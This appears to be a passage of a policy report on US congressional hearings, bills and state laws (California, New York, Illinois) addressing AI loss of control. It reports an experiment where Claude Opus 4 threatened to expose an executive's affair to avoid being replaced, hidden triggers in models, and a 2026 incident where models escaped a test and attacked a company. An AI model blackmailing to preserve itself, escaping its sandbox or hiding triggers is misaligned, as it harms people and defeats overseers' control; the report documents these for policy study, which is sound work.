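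| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Department of Homeland Security | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Introduced July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Commerce Department, with federal and state attorneys general | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and three others | In House Energy and Commerce Committee; also referred to Science |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Probably the Commerce Department | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Unpublished; talks stalled by late September 2026 |
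| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Unveiled September 2026 |

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, also prepared a kill switch bill, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI's part in the July attack, and he and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill.

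On 16 September three House Republicans and seven Democrats asked their leaders to act immediately. They called the recent incidents "warning shots" in their letter, quoted in Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). One signer, Gabe Amo, had managed the Remote Access Security Act debate for the Democrats in January, so at least one member was actively promoting both kinds of bill.

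### Committees and leaders

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill never left its first committee. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* records no action after the bill was introduced and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the same day. By the following June, it had been there almost nine months, about as long as Lawler's Remote Access Security Act took to pass the House.

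This is some evidence that the adversary bill advanced more easily, but the two bills started in different chambers. When Lawler's bill reached the Senate, it too stalled in committee. The Kill Switch and FRONTIER Acts are harder to compare with it, because their sponsors introduced them just before the August recess and then lost another six weeks to the election.

Cruz, whose committee had the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, was also helping to write the duty-of-care draft. He had cancelled an AI markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. In September he said the committee was "working hard" on a possible new markup but asked whether the two parties could agree, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

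A committee's approval might not have been enough in the House. The ten members who wrote to their leaders said committees had already reported dozens of bipartisan AI bills, which the House could take up at once. Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act before its recess, which lasted until after Election Day. Solender reports that Johnson warned Congress not to "smother American innovation". At a press conference on 15 September, he said of AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate."

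Johnson also said that the United States would lose its "edge to China" under a moratorium on AI development. He was using the foreign-adversary framing to argue against regulating American developers. The objection clearly applies to the Sanders–Casar pause, but none of the four bipartisan proposals included a general moratorium. The strongest powers in the two House bills would let the government stop a particular company's model after an incident or a finding of imminent risk.

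The Senate differs because its majority leader, John Thune, helped write the draft. Thune told reporters that it was the "right approach" but that it remained to be seen whether it "gets any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote, and several senators said that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day.

*Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 16 September that the chance to act before the midterms was "essentially shut". As the Senate began its last week before the elections, its only plausible AI measure concerned electricity costs, according to *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that Senate negotiators might not even introduce a bill before the election.

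### The president's "hoax" post

On 14 September President Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "hoax". He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Eight days later, at the United Nations, he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever won the race to superintelligence would win overall.

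Trump had also resisted some of the chip bills, but he agreed that China was a rival, and the argument was over how to beat it. With the loss-of-control bills, he denied that the danger existed. A sponsor who wanted his signature would have had to persuade him that the threat was real or present the bill as addressing something else.

Some Republicans openly disagreed with the president. Senator Thom Tillis, who was retiring, objected to the word "hoax" but still thought regulation should start with the industry. Defying the president would have been riskier for members who would need his support again. The post appeared just as Congress was deciding what to do before the recess, and it must have made a Republican-led vote less likely. It can't be the whole explanation, since the Hawley–Blumenthal bill had already spent almost a year in committee.

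The term "kill switch" had also become awkward for the administration because foreign governments already worried that Washington could cut off the AI models they used. Politico cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of such a switch.

### Disputes among supporters

Supporters of regulation disagreed about how far to go. Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI backed the Kill Switch Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that he praised the Obernolte–Trahan draft for its focus on loss of control but opposed its limits on state laws. On the superintelligence ban, he credited Sanders and Casar with taking the problem seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". ARI also backed the Kill Switch Act. It had run advertisements in Massachusetts in June urging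 Trahan to oppose a ban on state legislation.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was not part of the talks in mid-September. She wanted strong federal standards and independent testing, and she opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

The other bills also differed on who should be in charge. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, and Lieu and Moran chose Homeland Security. Trahan argued for the Commerce Department because it would work "out in the open" rather than "buried inside the national security apparatus".

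These differences are harder to settle than those among the chip bills. Congress could pass a ban on chip sales, a rule against smuggling and controls on chipmaking machines together, because each covers a different activity. But the FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's emergency order the only federal means of restricting a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, while the Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident that might well pose such a risk. Congress would have to rewrite at least one of the bills before it could sensibly pass both.

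These problems looked solvable, since Lieu, Obernolte and Trahan had all signed the letter asking for action. But Johnson refused to schedule a vote, so nobody in the House had to solve them. They probably mattered more in the Senate, where the majority leader was looking for a compromise.

### After the election

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. Pending bills will then lapse, and sponsors who reintroduce them will face Democratic committee chairs and floor leaders. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had already cited Trahan's work as an example of the party's efforts on AI. But Trump will keep his veto, and most legislation will still need 60 votes in the Senate.

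On 19 November, Moran and two Democrats, Representatives George Whitesides and Don Beyer, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus is a voluntary group with no power over bills. This one plans to endorse existing bipartisan bills, help write new ones and arrange briefings soon after serious incidents, according to Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026).

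The announcement of the AI safety caucus listed misuse, loss of control and threats to national security in one sentence, and cited the July attack and Anthropic's incidents as reasons to act. Seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans, as is Moran, a co-chair. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, called the seven Republicans' membership notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. Lieu, Obernolte, Trahan and Casar are members, so the caucus includes sponsors of all three House proposals. Another member, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, had called in September for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards.

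The Problem Solvers Caucus, another bipartisan House group, had made a similar request during Xi's visit to Washington, asking Trump for closer coordination with China on AI testing and incident reporting (Problem Solvers Caucus, 2026). Its members also wanted clear consequences for AI-enabled cyberattacks on American infrastructure. They evidently thought the United States could treat China as a threat and still work with it on safety.

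Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, combined the two framings differently on 7 December. She called for an immediate pause on developing advanced models and a halt to data-centre construction and to chip sales to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). The chip halt partly answers Johnson's objection that a pause at home would help China. But Slotkin also said Republicans "had their shot and they did absolutely nothing", which is unlikely to win over the Republican senators whose votes a pause would need.

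Slotkin also wants a joint House and Senate committee on AI, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. Slotkin (2026) wrote that it should have "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry". No committee can pass a law by itself, so this presumably means a committee that could send bills to the floor, unlike the House China committee. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* also argues for a joint committee, with particular concern about AI systems that automate AI research.

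A single committee with that power could settle which department should be in charge, a question that now falls to several committees. House Democrats have been planning a smaller version, a select committee on AI with subpoena power, and Jeffries is reportedly open to it. LaCasse notes that Democrats on the committees that already oversee AI may be hard to win over because they would have to share their authority.

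## What witnesses and members say in congressional hearings

Committee hearings rarely determine whether a bill passes, but their transcripts show who raised each danger and whether anyone else pursued it. In 2025, members of both parties asked about loss of control, often at hearings on another subject, but they seldom discussed it for long.

### How a hearing gets its subject

The chair of a committee or subcommittee comes from the majority party and chooses the topic, the title and most of the witnesses. The minority usually invites one. Each member gets about five minutes for both questions and answers, which leaves little time for follow-up.

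A hearing's title often names the danger in advance, and a witness who disputes the title still has to start from it. *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), an advisory the House Select Committee on China sent out a week before its June hearing "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", promised a discussion of how America could outpace authoritarian regimes in AI. *Transcript of Representative André Carson's Opening Statement* gives the title of another of the committee's hearings as "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge".

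Committees with a wider remit do this too. In April 2025 a House Science subcommittee held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". *Transcript* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025) lists the witnesses as three think-tank researchers and a computer scientist. One of the researchers, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, testified again in September at a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing on state AI laws. Chairs tend to invite people whose views they already know, so a danger that none of the regular witnesses works on may not come up unless a member raises it.

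### The Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings

The most detailed study of AI testimony, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), analyses an earlier series of six "Oversight of AI" hearings. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held them in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats had the majority, and heard 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses.

Leach first sorted the witnesses by employer and interest group, then did a thematic analysis, picking out passages of text, mostly about three lines long, and grouping them by the ideas they expressed. Three ideas kept coming up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in line with American values. Leach calls the third "AI nationalism".

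The paper says that witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, which is true only on a broad definition. Its table lists only industry affiliations for eight of the 21 witnesses, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Five more had past or present ties to the industry as well as other current or later work, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former OpenAI employee William Saunders. That makes 13 of 21, or 62%. Elsewhere the paper gives the industry's share as "ten of sixteen participants", which doesn't match the table but is about the same percentage. Several of the 13 were there to criticize the industry, so ties to it are a poor guide to what witnesses said.

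Some witnesses cited **competition with China** as a reason for light regulation. Rijul Gupta, who runs the deepfake-detection company DeepMedia, told the hearing on election deepfakes that "something needs to be done" but warned senators against copying China's state-driven rules, which he contrasted with America's market-driven tradition. William Dally of Nvidia said concerns about security and abuse had to be balanced against keeping the American lead. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, said China wanted AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party, while he wanted it to strengthen open societies.

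In these passages, the speakers cite China to oppose a style of regulation more than any particular clause. The most specific objection came from IBM's Christina Montgomery, who wanted rules for particular uses of AI and none for "the technology itself". Such rules would cover a bank that used a model to judge loan applications but not the model's training, where a loss-of-control rule would have to start. Leach counts her position as AI nationalism too, although the quoted passage is about protecting innovation and doesn't mention China.

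Witnesses and members also discussed catastrophic risk. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. He mentioned experts who wanted to pause development, but said, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Two witnesses in the series, Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause.

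Leach argues that belief in AI's inevitability led Blumenthal to give up on laws that would slow or meaningfully shape its development. Blumenthal's later record counts against the claim that he gave up on shaping it. In 2025 he and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican during the hearings, introduced the bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to federal testing.

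The study is openly critical. Leach thinks talk of future benefits distracts Congress from present harms such as discrimination and energy use, and describes AI models as machines that copy patterns without learning anything. That description is hard to reconcile with systems that find new mathematical results, one of which a House subcommittee heard about in September 2025. But the criticism of the witnesses' vagueness doesn't depend on whether AI models learn. Several witnesses promised cures for cancer or a solution to climate change without saying how AI would deliver them.

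The study has more serious limits for comparing the two framings. Leach did the coding alone and describes no check by a second reader, so another researcher might have sorted the same passages differently. The paper quotes examples of each theme but doesn't count how often the theme occurred. All five senators it quotes are Democrats, which leaves out Hawley. The paper is good evidence that industry witnesses and Democratic senators on one subcommittee shared certain assumptions, but it can't show how often anyone raised loss of control or whether Republicans responded differently.

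### Loss of control at the China committee

The 25 June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party shows how members respond when the topic is a foreign rival and witnesses bring up loss of control. The full transcript is in the committee's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

The Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, opened by calling AI the central technology of a "new Cold War". Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, then played a news clip of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun, followed by a scene from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight a rogue AI army. He described the army as a form of artificial general intelligence that had escaped human control. He almost immediately linked this scenario to China, saying that China was trying to dominate this technology, which would "surveil and suppress us at every turn".

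Krishnamoorthi said that AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it is safe". He was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require such systems to be aligned with human values. But the bill he and Moolenaar had ready to introduce that day, the No Adversarial AI Act, would keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies.

Two of the three witnesses also described both dangers. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that the United States was in two races with China, one for commercial and military advantage and the other towards superintelligence. He called the second race "humanity against time" because people might lose control of the result. He asked Congress for a classified programme to measure the risks of loss of control and weaponization. He also suggested a narrow dialogue with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed close. The Hawley–Blumenthal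 bill, introduced three months later, would test for both risks.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar case. His written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), calls winning the race "necessary but not sufficient" because "we have to get safety right". In person, he told the committee about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company and had access to emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive left it running. Clark said that models from every major developer behaved similarly in tests, but that nobody had yet seen this in the real world. He concluded, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China."

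That sentence uses a problem with American models as a reason to worry about Chinese ones. Clark did the same when Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether the blackmail experiment, which he found disturbing, should worry him. Clark said no, because American companies study such behavior and publish the results, while nobody would know if it occurred in a Chinese model. Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said that such hidden triggers were possible and very hard to find. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better", and then turned to another witness.

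Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had read that AI systems would soon do their own research and write their own rules, sometimes in ways "that we can't control". He asked how America could use this ability while denying it to China, and what red line China must not be allowed to cross. Beall answered a slightly different question, saying that the danger starts when any system can build its own successors, and that the government has to be involved in testing at that point. Moran "absolutely" agreed. Thirteen months later he co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which applies to such systems regardless of who builds them.

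Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI systems, and whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. She had used up her time, so she asked the witnesses to reply in writing, and nobody discussed the question at the hearing.

Four of the 14 members who spoke discussed loss of control, two from each party. Others talked about the same technology without treating it as a danger in itself. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. Seth Moulton, also a Democrat, wanted an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions but was "much less concerned" about whether Americans would follow its rules. Moolenaar's own questions were mainly about chips.

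Word counts show a similar pattern. Speakers said "race" about 40 times and "lose control" or "loss of control" four times, twice in Beall's opening statement and twice in Tokuda's question. These counts understate the attention loss of control received, because Krishnamoorthi, Dunn and Moran all described it in other words, and Beall sometimes used "race" to mean a race towards superintelligence.

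Beall, the witness most worried about uncontrollable AI, chose his words deliberately. He thanked Ashley Hinson, a Republican, for saying "weaponize" instead of "misuse", because strong language made the stakes clear. He evidently thought this committee would respond better to words about an enemy.

The China framing also gave members a reason to doubt safety rules. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, asked Clark how much getting safety right would hurt America's chances in the race. Clark said he saw no trade-off so far, and compared safety features to airbags and seat belts, which had helped carmakers sell more cars. Johnson asked Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist, much the same question. Mahnken answered "Absolutely", but was more concerned that America would worry too much about everything that could go wrong.

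Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked whether some high-risk systems should face mandatory third-party checks. Clark, a witness from a frontier developer who had just described his company's model attempting blackmail, said it was too early because experts first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year.

### Three hearings in September 2025

The Senate Commerce Committee's subcommittee on science and manufacturing met on 10 September to discuss the administration's AI Action Plan. Its only witness was Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, whose office was helping to carry out the plan. The hearing therefore had no independent witness to assess it.

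In the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), both parties' opening statements dealt with competition. Ted Budd, the Republican chairing the hearing, said that private enterprise would keep America ahead of China's state-backed developers. Tammy Baldwin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, called for clear guardrails but spent most of her time on cuts to research funding, which she said would make the country less competitive. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the full committee, wanted a "tech-NATO" to spread American standards and keep China from dominating data centres in the Middle East.

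Senator Ted Cruz, the full committee's Republican chairman, called the race with China "existential to the future of the American economy". People who warn about loss of control use "existential" to refer to the survival of humanity. Cruz then set out a five-part legislative framework that included free speech, fraud and conflicting state rules but not loss of control, although he said the list wasn't exhaustive. He also announced a bill that would let companies ask for two-year waivers from federal rules that hindered AI. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill reached his committee less than three weeks later.

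A week after that hearing, on 17 September, a House Oversight subcommittee held a broader one on the future of AI. Its Republican chair, Nancy Mace, asked what the biggest concern would be once AI could build its own successors. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, answered, "That we lose control in some manner" (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Shaping Tomorrow*, 2025). He said this could happen with the AIs themselves or through the spread of powerful abilities that institutions couldn't cope with.

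Mace imagined AI that could hack "every system, every grid everywhere", and Hammond agreed and added the example of a student breaking into a school's computers. Within three sentences, the conversation had moved from loss of control to criminal misuse of AI. In her second turn, Mace asked how to stop China from getting chips, and Hammond recommended the GAIN AI Act and described the Chip Security Act. Mace then asked the panel whether China was the greatest threat.

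Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, discussed runaway progress in more detail. He read out a passage in which the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". Hammond told Burlison that AI was already writing much of its developers' code and that Google's AlphaEvolve had improved on a mathematical result that had stood for decades. Burlison then turned to jobs and electricity without asking what would happen if the explosion got out of control.

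The Democrats' witness, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, accepted neither framing. She was sceptical of existential threats "for the foreseeable future" and warned that making victory over China the main goal would sideline consumer protection. The two Democrats who attended, Shontel Brown and Suhas Subramanyam, first asked about bias and jobs. So loss of control came up in this hearing because Republicans asked about it and a witness they had invited was ready to answer.

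The next day, the House Judiciary Committee held a hearing on preemption, or whether federal law should override state AI laws. The hearing's title, "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?", made the preference of its Republican chair, Darrell Issa, fairly clear. He said that a patchwork of state rules would cause America to lose its lead over China. In the House Committee on the Judiciary's *AI at a Crossroads* (2026), two of the four witnesses argued for limiting the states' role. The law professor Neil Richards opposed broad preemption, while David Bray of the Stimson Center, a think tank, mainly wanted to update existing laws.

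Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, one of the two witnesses who wanted to limit state regulation, said that AI had made it easier to create biological weapons and that defences hadn't kept up. He argued that regulating the training of frontier models should be left to the federal government, since state laws might hold back the AI that the country would need to defend itself. At the time, there were no federal rules to replace the state ones. Jamie Raskin, the full committee's senior Democrat, objected to this sort of reasoning, saying it would be dangerous to suppose that America must "become more like China to compete with China". He and other Democrats instead stressed harm to children. Parents whose children had died or been hurt after using chatbots and other online services attended the hearing.

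Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, made the only extended statement about losing control of AI. He said that even the creators of advanced AI largely didn't understand how it worked, and that it might reach "escape velocity" once it could improve itself, so this was something "we only get one shot at". He wanted more federal support for safety and alignment research, which he said developers had too little incentive to do. He used his whole five minutes for the statement and asked the witnesses no questions. None of the four witnesses had mentioned the subject in their opening remarks, and the next member to speak talked about copyright.

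Kiley's experience suggests why the choice of witnesses matters. When a member raises a danger, the discussion is likely to go no further unless a witness works on it. At the China committee, Beall and Clark had already told members about superintelligence and the blackmail experiment, so Dunn and Moran could ask them about these subjects. Hammond gave Mace and Burlison the same opportunity, and cited Clark's June forecast that transformative AI could arrive by the end of 2026.

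### After July 2026

Clark could truthfully tell Dunn that the most alarming behavior appeared only in extreme experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of a test and attacked a real company. After that, members could ask witnesses about an actual event, and a reassurance like Clark's would be much harder to believe.

It did not change who chooses a hearing's topic. The House committees jointly interviewed Nvidia's Jensen Huang in December, after the spy scandal, and the chip bills were the ones that stood to benefit.

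The new House AI safety caucus plans to hold briefings, and it can choose the speakers without the committee chairs. A briefing is weaker than a hearing because a caucus can't subpoena a company or put its executives under oath. But Moran, one of the caucus's leaders, and Khanna, a member, both questioned Clark in 2025, and at the briefings they can raise loss of control again without needing a hearing about China.

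## State laws that name loss of control

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law that treats an AI model's escape from its developer's control as a catastrophic risk. None of these laws defines that risk by reference to a foreign state. The laws are the best evidence that American legislators will act on loss of control, although they impose much lighter duties than a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024.

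### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, introduced that earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and expensive modified versions of them. The full text is in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an online database of AI laws.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training and every copy of the model under its control. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm". If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor every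 year and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill also applied to companies that rent out computing power. They would have had to identify customers who bought enough to train a covered model, and be able to shut down those customers' models. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations.

The bill's list of critical harms covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, major cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, serious crimes committed by a model with limited human oversight, and other harms of similar gravity. Loss of control was not on the list, but several of the bill's duties, most obviously the shutdown requirement, would have made sense only if a developer might lose control of a model. Reportable incidents also included the "escape" of a model's weights and a model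 acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, if either increased the risk of a critical harm.

The California Senate first passed the bill 32–1 in May 2024, with seven senators not voting, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024), which lists four sponsors, all Democrats. Opposition had grown by late August, when the final votes were 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Democrats had enough seats in both chambers to pass the bill alone, but at least two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, are among the 48 Assembly members that FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists in favor.

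### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve". The objections were to the method:

- The bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialized models turned out to be just as dangerous.
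- It took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, so strict rules would apply to a large model's most basic functions.
- It was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their abilities were heading.

The first objection is reasonable, since computing power is only a rough guide to danger. But it can't have been decisive, because a year later Newsom signed a law with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The third objection is harder to answer, because good evidence about a catastrophe may arrive too late. A California State Assembly committee analysis of the later bill quoted a warning that early measures might prove unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could make the risk impossible to mitigate.

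Newsom did not discuss loss of control in his veto message, which he began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Much of the technology industry had opposed the bill.

### SB 53 and the list of catastrophic risks

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

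The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk in almost the same terms as the later FRONTIER Act in Congress, with the same thresholds of 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
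- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

The first item is mainly about misuse and the third is about loss of control. The second could be about either, since a criminal might set a model to work unsupervised, or the model might start an attack nobody intended.

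Nearly all of the law's safety duties refer to "catastrophic risk" as a whole, so legislators can support the law without agreeing on which danger is more likely. One who thinks runaway AI is science fiction can support it because of biological weapons, alongside a colleague who worries mainly about runaway AI. The European Union's rules for the most capable models use a similar list of dangers.

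The drawback of this method is that developers have no separate duty to prevent loss of control. They must consider it along with the other risks, but they largely decide how much attention it gets. The harm threshold also applies, so a loss of control that caused only modest damage would not meet the definition unless far worse harm had been foreseeable.

A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about the risk, and how it secures the model's weights. The framework must also cover the risk that a model the company uses internally will get around oversight. Internal use matters because a company may use a powerful model to write code or do research for months before selling it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must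 send the state a confidential summary of any assessments of its internal use.

When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add a summary of its risk assessments. The law also protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks and bans materially false statements about those risks.

A large developer can be fined for breaking the commitments in its framework, but the law mostly lets the company decide what those commitments are. A vague promise is therefore safer for the company than a precise one, though a framework that is too vague might not count as describing the company's approach.

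The encyclopedia entry *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* attributes a 29–8 vote on 13 September 2025 to the Assembly. The tally must be the Senate's, because 29 votes cannot pass a bill in the 80-seat Assembly. Democrats held 30 of the Senate's 40 seats, so the total is consistent with a party-line vote but doesn't prove one.

### What changed between the two California bills

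| | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (enacted, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control in the definition of harm | Not listed separately | One of three listed causes |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm | None; the findings mention "due care" |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop training and all copies it controls | No requirement |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; developer must publish a report |
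| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None; developer must describe its use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Penalties on developers | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% for repeat violations | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Companies renting out computing power | Must identify large customers and be able to shut them down | No duties |
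| Oversight body | New Board of Frontier Models | Existing Office of Emergency Services receives reports |

California's SB 53 names loss of control more clearly than SB 1047 did, but it drops the earlier bill's strongest safeguards against it. SB 1047 would have let the state sue a developer for releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. The same release would be lawful under SB 53 if the developer had published the required documents truthfully and followed its own framework.

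The difference in penalties is also large. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, SB 1047 allowed penalties of up to 10% of the model's training cost for a first violation and 30% for a later one. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. SB 53 has the advantage that the state can fine a developer for a missing report before anyone is hurt.

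SB 53's narrower reporting duty might not cover the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. The law requires a report on loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and this attack was on computer systems. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so the exception for tests might not apply, but it is unclear whether breaking out of the test environment involved deception. SB 1047 would have covered the attack more easily because its list of incidents included both unrequested autonomous behavior and a critical failure of technical controls, although the state would still have had to show an increased risk of critical harm.

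### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version resembled SB 1047. It barred developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

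Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. She objected that the original placed "broad compliance obligations" on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature repealed the original text and replaced it with one based on California's. Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

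The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the California definition almost word for word, including "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" and the items on weapons and unsupervised crimes. California's findings name loss of control as a reason for the law, but the corresponding New York passage refers only to "capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", so someone who read only New York's findings would not learn that the act covers loss of control.

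The new version drops the ban on dangerous releases and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The remaining duties are mostly the same disclosures that California requires, with some additions. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must file a statement naming their main owners with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can also write further rules, so New York could make the duties more demanding without a new statute.

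The rewrite dropped a provision that might have covered some foreign models. The 2025 bill treated a small model as a frontier model if its developer had "distilled" it from a larger one, that is, trained it on the larger model's outputs. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* notes that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling ChatGPT. The final definition depends only on computing power. MultiState also expected the law to become a de facto national standard, because it covers any frontier model that operates in New York, wherever the developer is.

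Republicans evidently supported even the stricter version. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* describes the Senate's June 2025 vote as nearly unanimous. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) gives 58–1 for the Senate's January vote on the rewrite. The same figure also appears for the 2025 vote, so one of the two may be a copying error. Democrats held only about 41 of the 63 seats, so 58 votes for either version would have required well over a dozen Republicans.

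### Illinois's SB 315

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a comprehensive frontier AI law and the first to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same three-part definition of catastrophic risk, including the wording about a model evading control. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from 2027, publish a framework from 2028, and report incidents within 72 hours.

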